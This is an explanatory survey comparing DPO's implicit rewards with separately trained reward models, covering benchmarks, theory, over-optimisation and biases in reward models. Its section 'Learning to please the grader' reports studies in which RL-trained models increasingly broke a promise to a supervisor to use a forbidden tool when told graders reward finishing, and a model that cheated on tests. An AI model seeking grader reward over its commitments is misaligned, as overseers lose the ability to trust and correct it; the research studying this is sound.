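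*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a judge can adapt to what a user wants. Each item has four responses in different styles and a prompt that makes one of them the right choice. For example, a definition of armed robbery should be terse if the user needs it for legal documents and chatty if it's for a workshop for teenagers. When picking the better of two responses, the DPO version of Tülu 3 was right 55.4% of the time, and an explicit reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter backbone was right 62.7% of the time. The best explicit model of that size scored 70.0%. When picking the best of four, where guessing would score 25%, the DPO model scored 31.1% and the explicit model with the same backbone scored 39.3%.

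The 7-point gap between the Tülu models is more informative than the 15-point gap to the leader, which had newer and different training data. But Zhou and Li did not train either Tülu model, so they could not make sure the two models' training data matched. They also reworded only the prompts, not the responses, so their test does not cover the mechanism Razin and colleagues found.

| Comparison | Same starting model? | Same preference data? | Better judge |
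|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Tie on familiar data, explicit on most other data |
| Razin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Explicit on reworded responses, often implicit on new subjects |
| Liu, Yao and colleagues | Same model family | Yes | Implicit |
| Zhou and Li, the two Tülu 3 models | Yes | Not controlled | Explicit |
| Zhou and Li, full ranking | No | No | Explicit |
| Lambert and colleagues, full ranking | No | No | Explicit |

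The first two rows deserve the most weight because the researchers trained both judges themselves. These rows suggest that the implicit reward does judge worse than a separate model, though the gap varies and is widest when good answers use words absent from the training data.

### Scoring without the right reference model

When an evaluator has the policy but not its reference model, accuracy averaged over the four datasets falls from 59.6% to 50.1% (last column of the RM-Bench results). The implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit models with the reference model, but is no better than chance without it.

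Lambert and colleagues found the same problem in 14 models trained with DPO. Every model lost between 4.5 and 18 points of accuracy on RewardBench when scored without its reference model. The 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model fell from 78.8% to 62.9%. Almost all held steady or improved on reasoning, while safety scores fell by about 10 to 49 points.

Using a similar but incorrect reference model was no better, and brought accuracy down to about the level of guessing. This mistake is easy to make with someone else's model. Lambert and colleagues note that the developers of Mixtral and the Qwen chat models reported using DPO without clearly documenting the reference model.

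Some evaluations score a policy even when its reference model is unavailable. In that case, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1, which leaves only the policy's own probability. A poor result obtained this way is weak evidence about the implicit reward that DPO trained.

Razin and colleagues built a version without a reference model, and it did not collapse like this. That suggests the damage comes from removing a reference model that training had relied on.

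### What a team can infer from a log-ratio

With the correct reference model, a log-ratio measures exactly how training changed the probability of a response. Suppose a team scores two replies to a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. If "You're right, it's Sydney" has a log-ratio of 0.5 and "It's actually Canberra" has one of −0.3, training has made the flattering reply more likely and the correction less likely. This is direct evidence of a problem, even if the implicit reward is inaccurate on other responses.

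The reverse result, a lower score for the flattering sentence, would be less reassuring. It would show that training had discouraged that sentence, but the policy might still have become more likely to write "Yes, Sydney is the capital", just as "sure" lost probability when the labeller preferred "yes". An explicit reward model can make mistakes about rewordings too, and it lost almost 9 points on the paraphrased and translated UltraFeedback responses. But a low score from it is more likely to apply to the meaning of the sentence.

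As the Hamiltonian-cycle test showed, a good ranking is also weak evidence of how often the policy writes good answers. A team has to sample from the policy to learn what it usually writes.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the implicit reward is a reasonable substitute for an explicit one when the training set is large and the responses being ranked resemble it. It is riskier for labelling another model's responses or screening text in a new style. A team can measure the risk by taking labelled pairs from the intended use, having a language model reword both responses, and counting how often the ranking stays the same. Razin and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4.1's paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept their meaning, so the rewording is fairly reliable.

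## Which route gives the better policy, and why?

A separate reward model generally scores unfamiliar responses more accurately than a DPO policy's implicit reward, but more accurate scoring doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to the same policy. In practice, two-stage training often produces a better one, and researchers disagree about why.

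### The same data by two routes

To find out where practice differs from theory, Swamy and colleagues made the two routes as similar as they could. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 117,000 example summaries. From each resulting checkpoint, they trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on the same set of about 93,000 preference pairs. The reward model had the same network as the policy except for its last layer.

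The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. The policy was trained on these pairs with DPO, using the same settings as before. Because both routes used DPO, a difference in optimiser could not explain the result, as it could in the many other comparisons that set DPO against PPO. The drawback is that the "two-stage" policy never went through reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

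GPT-4o compared the results on 600 posts. Policies trained on the reward model's rankings won clearly more often than those trained on the original pairs, by 10 to 12 percentage points in one set of runs. The number of training steps did not explain the lead. The reward model also improved a policy that had already been through DPO on the same human judgements, and by more than a second pass of ordinary DPO did. Because the policies might have learned to exploit GPT-4o's preferences as a judge, Swamy and colleagues also measured how well each policy met the training objective itself, and the policy trained with the reward model was still ahead.

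### Explanations that fall short

A policy may learn more from its own responses than from those of another source, but Swamy and colleagues object that this explanation lacks a mechanism. A reward model trained on the old pairs labelled the new responses, so the labels added no new information about what people prefer.

Another possible cause of the gap is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model on responses outside its dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but earlier experiments that added an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap, and SimPO does well with no reference model. Swamy and colleagues also used the same form of regularisation on both routes in their own runs.

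Extra samples might make it easier to find a good policy even if they add no information, just as extra digits make a sudoku easier when the original ones already determine the answer. To test this, the team generated and ranked summaries for more posts, nearly tripling the training data, but the win rate hardly changed.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data, and the human comparisons covered summaries from many models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, in which one model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the better summary in each comparison. A reward model trained on this dataset still improved the DPO policy.

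Finally, reward models might score unfamiliar responses more accurately. The team tested this by comparing three scorers built from the same starting model and data: a separate reward model, a policy that scores a response by adding up its token log-probabilities, and a DPO policy, whose score also involves the reference model. On held-out pairs from the familiar dataset, the separate model was the most accurate, followed by the token-wise scorer and then DPO. The order was the same when the scorers were used to select the best of N new summaries, as N grew. The separate model may therefore have an advantage on unfamiliar responses, but this seems to come from its advantage on familiar ones, which needs its own explanation. Lin and colleagues, however, found a tie on familiar data.

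None of these tests fully rules out an explanation, and several causes could act together. The argument against the value of fresh samples is the weakest of the five because it is based on how much information the samples contain, not on how easily a network can learn from them.

### A judge may be easier to learn than a writer

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging text well can be simpler to learn than writing it well. They give the example of a maze. To judge a route, a model needs only one rule, that the route must reach the goal without crossing a wall. To find a route, it needs to know which way to turn at every junction. A limited number of comparisons might teach the rule but not all the turns.

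Language has a similar asymmetry. Suppose that a correct explanation of the blue sky earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The reference model goes on to a correct explanation 90% of the time if it begins with "Air", and 30% of the time if it begins with "Sunlight". The reward model only has to recognise a correct explanation. The optimal policy has to give each opening word a value that reflects everything that might follow it. At β = 1, these values are

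$$\log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93 \quad\text{for “Air”}, \qquad \log(0.3e + 0.7) = 0.42 \quad\text{for “Sunlight”}.$$

The policy also needs such a value at every later word. DPO's score for a response is built from these values, so DPO still has to learn them even though its loss is written in terms of rewards. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but finding the optimal policy for a given reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem.

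On this account, the first stage of two-stage training picks a simple reward, and the second stage works out the policy for it. Theorem 3.1 makes the idea precise. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of simple reward models, and let $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ be the set of policies that are optimal for at least one of them. Then

$$\pi_{\text{two-stage}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})} \log P(\text{preferences} \mid r_\pi),$$

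where $r_\pi$ is the score that policy π implies. Two-stage training finds the policy that best fits the preferences, as single-stage training does, but it searches a smaller set. The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy in the smaller set fitted the preferences better, its implied score would be a simple reward that fitted them better than the one the first stage chose, and the first stage chose the best.

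The theorem assumes that the policy network can represent the optimal policy for the chosen reward, and that the best policy in the smaller set implies a reward in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$. It holds for any set of rewards, simple or complicated, so it does not show that real reward models are simple. To support that claim, Swamy and colleagues rely on their own experiments and on other research suggesting that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first.

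One such experiment varied the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This makes sense if judging summaries is easy. On other tasks, the judge's size can matter. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a policy with 1.7 billion parameters improved when it trained against a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on the policy's responses. When the judge was a 1.7-billion-parameter model given the same training, the policy did no better than when that model judged with only a prompt. Checking a mathematical answer may require much of the skill needed to find it.

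The explanation also predicts that two-stage training should lose its lead when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two ways of arranging this:

- They asked for two-word summaries. With so few words, there is little planning to do, and a policy is about as simple as the reward it serves. The reward model added at most about 1 point to the win rate.
- They rewarded a summary for overlapping with the words of one particular human-written summary. A perfect judge would have to know that human summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. The reward model brought no improvement, although another pass of DPO brought a little, so there was still room to improve.

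These are the paper's most persuasive results, because they tested a specific prediction that could have failed. But they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for one policy to beat another. And a reward model that cannot predict what a particular person wrote will rank new summaries badly, which would spoil the policy's training data whichever explanation is right.

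A further prediction is that the lead should disappear with unlimited preference data, because the policy would learn everything directly from the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of their dataset and found a roughly constant lead. They conclude that eliminating the lead in summarisation would take far more data than they had. That is possible, but the prediction remains untested.

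The Hamiltonian-cycle test also counts against part of this explanation. Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward could recognise valid routes almost perfectly even though its policy never wrote one. Swamy and colleagues use the difficulty of writing to explain both the quality of the policies and DPO's lower accuracy as a judge. The test result counts against only the second claim, since a policy that judges well but writes badly is the kind a team would hope to improve with a second stage.

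### When a network cannot represent what people want

The equivalence theorems assume that the policy can represent whatever the preferences require. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others as well. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does under such constraints. It looks for the closest match to people's true reward among the implicit rewards that the policy can express. "Closest" depends on the data, because each pair of responses counts in proportion to how often labellers compared it:

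$$r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \,\in\, \text{expressible}} \;\sum_{a,\,b} n_{a,b}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{true}}(a \text{ beats } b)\,\|\,P_r(a \text{ beats } b)\big)$$

Here $n_{a,b}$ is the number of comparisons between responses a and b, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted win rate is from the true one.

Their counterexample can be shown with the blue-sky answers. The true rewards of A, B and C are still 1, 0 and 2, but the reference model now writes each answer a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, 1 and $e^{-\theta}$. Raising θ makes A more likely relative to B but C less likely, and lowering it does the opposite, so the policy cannot favour both A and C over B. Suppose that nearly all of an unlimited set of comparisons are between A and B. People prefer A, and DPO can match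 their preference only by raising θ to 1, which makes C, the best answer, rare.

A separate reward model is free to give each answer its own score, so it learns all three rewards, even from rare comparisons. The second stage can then see that favouring C pays best. At β = 1 the results are:

| | Reference model | DPO | Two-stage training | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (reward 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
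| Probability of B (reward 0) | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Probability of C (reward 2) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 | 1.20 |

DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training, even with perfect labels, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If most comparisons had been between A and C, DPO would have favoured C. Two-stage training is less sensitive to the mix of comparisons, as long as the reward model is trained on enough examples of each comparison to learn the scores.

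AuxDPO, in the last column, is Gopalan and colleagues' repair. It needs no reward model. It gives every response in the training data an extra adjustable number δ and adds it to the implicit reward in the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\text{chosen}) - \hat r(\text{rejected}) + \delta_{\text{chosen}} - \delta_{\text{rejected}}\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big\|\,\text{average of } \delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\big\|^2$$

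Without the second term, the extra numbers could fit all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. That term confines them to the part of the reward that the policy cannot act on. In the example, it forces A and C to have the same δ. Training settles on 1.5 for both, which leaves values the policy can express, −0.5 for A and +0.5 for C. The policy therefore moves towards C regardless of the mix of comparisons. It moves less than it would in two-stage training, because Gopalan and colleagues derived the method for large values of β, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

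An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, before preference training on UltraFeedback. It answered 27.1% correctly after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The experiments show that AuxDPO improves on DPO, but not whether it performs as well as two-stage training, because they compare it only with DPO and two DPO variants.

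Reward models have limits too. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) consider both kinds of weakness together in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They measure a policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty and, for this part of the analysis, assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
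| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both routes are equally good | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

In the bottom-right case, the two routes tie if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scores. Online DPO can then beat both if it gets true preference labels on its latest responses. In the bottom-left case, even online DPO with a carefully designed sampling scheme may not catch up.

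Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak.

Shi and colleagues expect weak policies to be a more common problem than weak reward models, since a policy has to learn the value of every partial answer and a reward model only has to score complete ones. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper because PPO's reward model was poor. That cannot be the full explanation, because DPO also beat PPO when PPO had direct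 access to the true reward.

They also argue that DPO can do worse when preference data are scarce. Suppose people care about only 10 of 1,000 features of a response. After n comparisons, a method that looks for a reward with few features can learn it with an error of roughly (10 × log 1,000)/n, or 69/n. DPO's error is at least about 1,000/n, because the value of an opening word combines the reward with what the reference model tends to write next, and so depends on nearly all the features. Ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as much data to reach the same error.

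The proof covers only two-token responses, and achieving this rate requires searching over combinations of features, which is impractical at scale. The guarantee for a practical version is much looser, and it does not establish any advantage at the dataset sizes where DPO's limit applies. The experiments are still consistent with the theory, since GPT-2 reward models trained on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs pulled ahead of DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank.

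### Fresh responses or a separate scorer?

Unlike basic DPO, two-stage training scores fresh responses from the policy with a separate reward model. It is hard to train on fresh responses without some separate way to score them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that online methods need an annotator or a reward model available during training, which can add a lot to the cost.

The cleanest way to separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the reward model is to keep the fresh responses and change how they are scored. When Lin and colleagues did this with a small Gemma model, most of the gain depended on choosing the preferred responses with an explicit reward model rather than the implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues saw the same pattern without further training. A DPO model could improve its summaries by writing several and keeping the one its implicit reward scored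 highest, but a separate reward model chose significantly better ones.

Fresh responses can also help when neither route has a learned reward model. *Aletheia* (2026) trains models to judge computer code, a task in which a program can check the verdicts. On a test of picking the best of several programs, GRPO trained on current responses beat DPO trained on stored ones by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 14 billion. A learned reward model cannot explain that lead, although the two algorithms differ in other ways besides the freshness of their responses. At 14 billion parameters, DPO caught up with a version of GRPO that generates responses in large batches and reuses them for several updates, at less than a quarter of the cost.

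Some theory supports the value of fresh data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO step raises the probability of a response if it wins more often than the current policy predicts. A response that never appears in the data provides no such signal, so a dataset with few excellent answers does little to help the policy find them. Sampling from an improving policy supplies more. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that DPO on responses from the current policy beats DPO on old ones and improves steadily from round to round.

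This theory does not resolve Swamy and colleagues' puzzle. Kim and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues in their analysis of online DPO, assume that every new pair gets a label from the true reward. New responses with new human labels add information, so we would expect them to help. Swamy and colleagues' reward model, however, learned only from the old labels.

Fresh data is not always better either, because a policy that cannot yet write good answers learns little from comparing its own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained three models for two rounds, with every combination of the model's own current responses and stored ones. Llama-3 did better with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr benefited from its own responses only after a round on stored ones. Phi-2, the least advanced in its preference training, did better with stored responses in both rounds.

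### Over-optimisation on both routes

Removing the reward model does not solve the usual problem with reward models, which is that a policy learns to exploit their mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two other single-stage methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven values of β, so that some policies could move much further from the reference model than others.

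The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, first rose with distance from the reference model and then fell. Where β allowed a large distance, most runs were at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and got worse from then on. The smallest models suffered soonest. IPO, whose loss stops rewarding a policy for widening the gap within a pair beyond a fixed margin, suffered least. The curves even fitted a formula that earlier researchers had found for two-stage training:

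$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

R is the policy's quality, and a and b are constants that depend on the set-up. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the shared shape matters more than the exact formula.

The causes probably differ. In two-stage training, the policy writes responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores some of them too highly. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its loss barely constrains the probabilities of responses outside the dataset. Suppose one labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with a third response, C. If the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy with the same probabilities minimises the DPO loss. A policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92 also minimises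 it, even if C is gibberish, because the probabilities of A and B have shrunk by the same factor. In two-stage training, if the reward model scored all three equally, the KL penalty would hold the policy at the reference probabilities.

In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods they tested moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data, while the probability of the sequences in the pair fell.

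It is less certain which route loses more quality to over-optimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes single-stage methods as more susceptible and reduces the damage by reweighting the loss. Rafailov and colleagues' curves show a similar pattern, but they did not train two-stage policies alongside their own, so the curves don't show which route loses more quality. A two-stage team has one extra warning sign, because it can see when a rising reward diverges from outside ratings of the same responses.

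### Learning to please the grader

A policy that trains against a scorer may also learn about the scorer itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards, where a grader is anything that scores its output. In ordinary use, such a model is hard to tell from one that does what its developers want, because graders normally reward the same behavior.

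Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research gave models false beliefs that graders and OpenAI's leadership want different things. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward finishing the task at all costs, while the leadership demands honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on texts with the opposite claims. Each copy promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then got a task that it could finish only with that tool. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how far a model follows what it believes graders want rather than what it believes the leadership wants.

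They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. It grew similarly for trivial matters of coding style, such as which kind of loop to write. When the invented documents described a conflict between users and the developer and didn't mention a grader, the gap changed little over the run, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

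*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) checks its method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. This version shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning against graders can teach a model to aim for whatever they score highly, but it comes mainly from one training run. It also concerns graders in general rather than reward models fitted to human preferences, and it includes no DPO-trained model for comparison. A DPO policy gets no scores for its own attempts, so it probably has fewer chances to learn what a grader scores highly. It could still learn this from its data if a grader with consistent quirks chose the preferred responses.

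Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking in a model may be difficult to train away. If developers penalise the model for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader checks for broken promises. Its scores would then improve while it kept seeking reward, and this could happen even if the reward model worked perfectly.

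## Does testing a reward model tell you what the policy will do?

If Højmark and colleagues are right, even a perfect reward model does not guarantee a good policy. Teams that test reward models rely on the weaker claim that a fault in the reward model is likely to appear in the policy, and that finding no faults makes a bad policy less likely. Researchers have plenty of evidence that reward models have faults, but much less on how far those faults carry over to the policy.

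### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, computer code and emoji. Because the search is exhaustive, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, even if nobody suspected them.

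Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, yet they scored the possible answers very differently. They also systematically gave low scores to words for certain groups of people, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". One 2-billion-parameter model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and "blacks" a score of −9.25, close to its scores for "killers" and "massacres". Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful text caused this. Hateful responses often name these groups, so a reward model might learn to penalise the name itself.

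It is less clear what this predicts about a policy. At β = 1, a gap of 13.8 points multiplies the odds of "LOVE" over "blacks" by about a million, so a policy trained on these scores would almost never answer with either "blacks" or "killers", and their similar scores would make no visible difference. The bias would matter if it carried over to longer responses, for example if a history answer that names a group scored lower than one that avoids the name, but a team would have to test that separately.

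The same search is harder to run on a policy. When Christian and colleagues looked at the word probabilities of fine-tuned language models, common opening words such as "The" and "A" crowded out the meaningful answers. The researchers note that a different prompt might have worked better.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the answers that Americans from different demographic groups gave in opinion surveys. The models varied in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting them to take another group's point of view did not correct this.

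Elle also writes that reward models with the same rankings will train language models to the same outcome. That is true of best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but false of the standard training objective. Suppose a second reward model gives the blue-sky answers A, B and C scores of 1.9, 0 and 2 instead of 1, 0 and 2. The order is unchanged, so both models get the same result on a test that counts correct choices. But at β = 1, the optimal policy for the second model writes the dull answer A 65% of the time and the clear answer C 29% of the time, compared with 43% and 47% for the first model.

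### Values left over from pre-training

Two of the ten reward models had the same developer and the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with two word lists from psychology, one for agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "ability"), and one for communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). Across 54 versions of the prompt, the Llama-based models rated agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models rated communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt was a request for the worst thing ever, as it should if the models really differ in what they favour.

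The split existed before any preference training. Christian and colleagues found it in the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma themselves, both in the chat versions and in those that were only pre-trained. They also calculated the implicit reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, using a log-ratio like the one in DPO but giving little weight to tokens that neither model would write. "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" scored lowest.

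They trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see whether preference data could remove the difference. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. In runs on a second dataset, using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference. This result covers one pair of base models and one pair of values. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's training method deliberately preserves features of the original language model.

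A DPO policy also inherits this bias, because it too starts from a pre-trained model. But testing its implicit reward can miss the bias. If DPO leaves the balance between "Love" and "Freedom" unchanged, both words have a log-ratio of 0, so the implicit reward looks neutral even though the policy still prefers one of them. A separate reward model would show the preference in its scores.

Christian and colleagues expect these biases to reach the policy, since training favours the highest-scoring responses. They did not test this by training policies on the reward models.

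### A bias removed or a bias moved

A sceptic can accept all of these findings and still object that they concern the wrong responses. A team tests its reward model on an audit distribution, a set of prompts and responses collected in advance. The policy trains on its own responses, which change as it learns, and users see only what the finished policy writes. On this view, only the trained policy is worth testing.

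Lamparth and colleagues formalize the objection for the common case where a team finds a bias in its reward model and corrects it. Suppose that people care only about the quality of a response, but the reward model has learned to add up its length, confidence and quality. In the audit distribution, these three features are unrelated. The team subtracts length from the reward and tests again. The correction looks perfect because the reward no longer depends on length and still depends on confidence and quality exactly as before.

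What the policy does depends on how the features go together in the reference model's responses. If they follow a normal distribution with averages of 0, training moves the average of each feature to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\text{feature},\, r).$$

Subtracting length from the reward therefore lowers each feature's average by its covariance with length, divided by β. The examples below, adapted from the proof, show the effects at β = 1 for four possible reference models. Every feature has variance 1, and confidence and quality are unrelated.

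| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better responses, but more overconfident |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias moved from length to confidence |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit distribution are identical in all four rows, so any score a team calculates on the audit distribution is identical too (Theorem 3.9). The theorem covers accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and every combination of them, and it holds even if the team knows the true quality of every test response.

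In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, not negatively correlated as in the table, so confidence falls when the team corrects for length. Lamparth and colleagues still count this as moving the bias, because their definition includes any change in an untargeted bias, up or down. The definition is broad enough to include some changes that a team might welcome.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also relies on the test responses coming from somewhere other than the reference model. Lamparth and colleagues point out that if a team samples its test responses from the reference model and knows β, it can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will write. For example, 100 blue-sky answers in the reference model's proportions would include 50 of A, 30 of B and 20 of C. At β = 1, their total weights are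 136, 30 and 148, which gives C a share of 47%, the same as in the optimal policy.

This estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the policy far from its starting point. Suppose the reference model also writes a nonsensical answer D once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 3. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes D less than 0.1% of the time. At β = 0.1, it writes D 92% of the time. A test sample of 100 answers from the reference model has only a 1% chance of containing D, so it would probably miss the error. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest under heavy optimisation and fairly weak when the policy stays close to its starting point.

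### What a length penalty did to a policy

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty on real policies, and the correction went wrong. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained four policies at each setting. They then asked the policies questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test, and had them state how likely each answer was to be right.

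| | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

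A team that measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty of 8 a success.

The fall in TriviaQA accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence, so it is debatable whether the penalty moved the bias to confidence or simply damaged the model. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because with four policies per setting, the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Sycophancy did not change significantly, although Lamparth and colleagues had reason to expect that it might. Eight language models gave 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could favour them.

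They also retested published corrections, including one that adjusts rewards so that they no longer rise with length. Across all the responses in a benchmark, this correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training and best-of-N compare responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter responses. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whichever direction that had taken. With one reward model, best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points. This failure counts less against reward-model testing than the trivia result does, because testing the reward model within prompts revealed it without anyone training a policy.

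Few researchers who publish such corrections look for side effects in the policy. Of the 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey, five show the policy's quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the retests. Twelve measure an improvement in the policy but not whether a stated set of other biases changed. The remaining 13 do not measure the policy's quality. None of the 30 measures whether the policy became more confident.

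### Testing the reward model through a policy

Lamparth and colleagues' remedy is to compare what policies write with and without the correction. Their Theorem 3.10 states that this is enough to separate the outcomes, provided that the team can measure true quality and every bias that matters. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since the changes in quality and in other biases are what define the outcomes. The practical advice is more useful:

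- Use the original and the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, starting from the same reference model.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses, along with quality, and use a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria.
- Report how widely the reward scores spread before and after the correction. A change in the spread acts like a change in β, even if the rankings stay the same.
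- Repeat the test with a second reference model from a different family.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker one helps, the team overshot. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

Best-of-N is the easier way to preview the policy's behavior because it requires no training. But it uses only the ranking of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them, so a short training run is a safer check on their spread. Even a full set of tests can show only that the bias did not move to any of the features measured.

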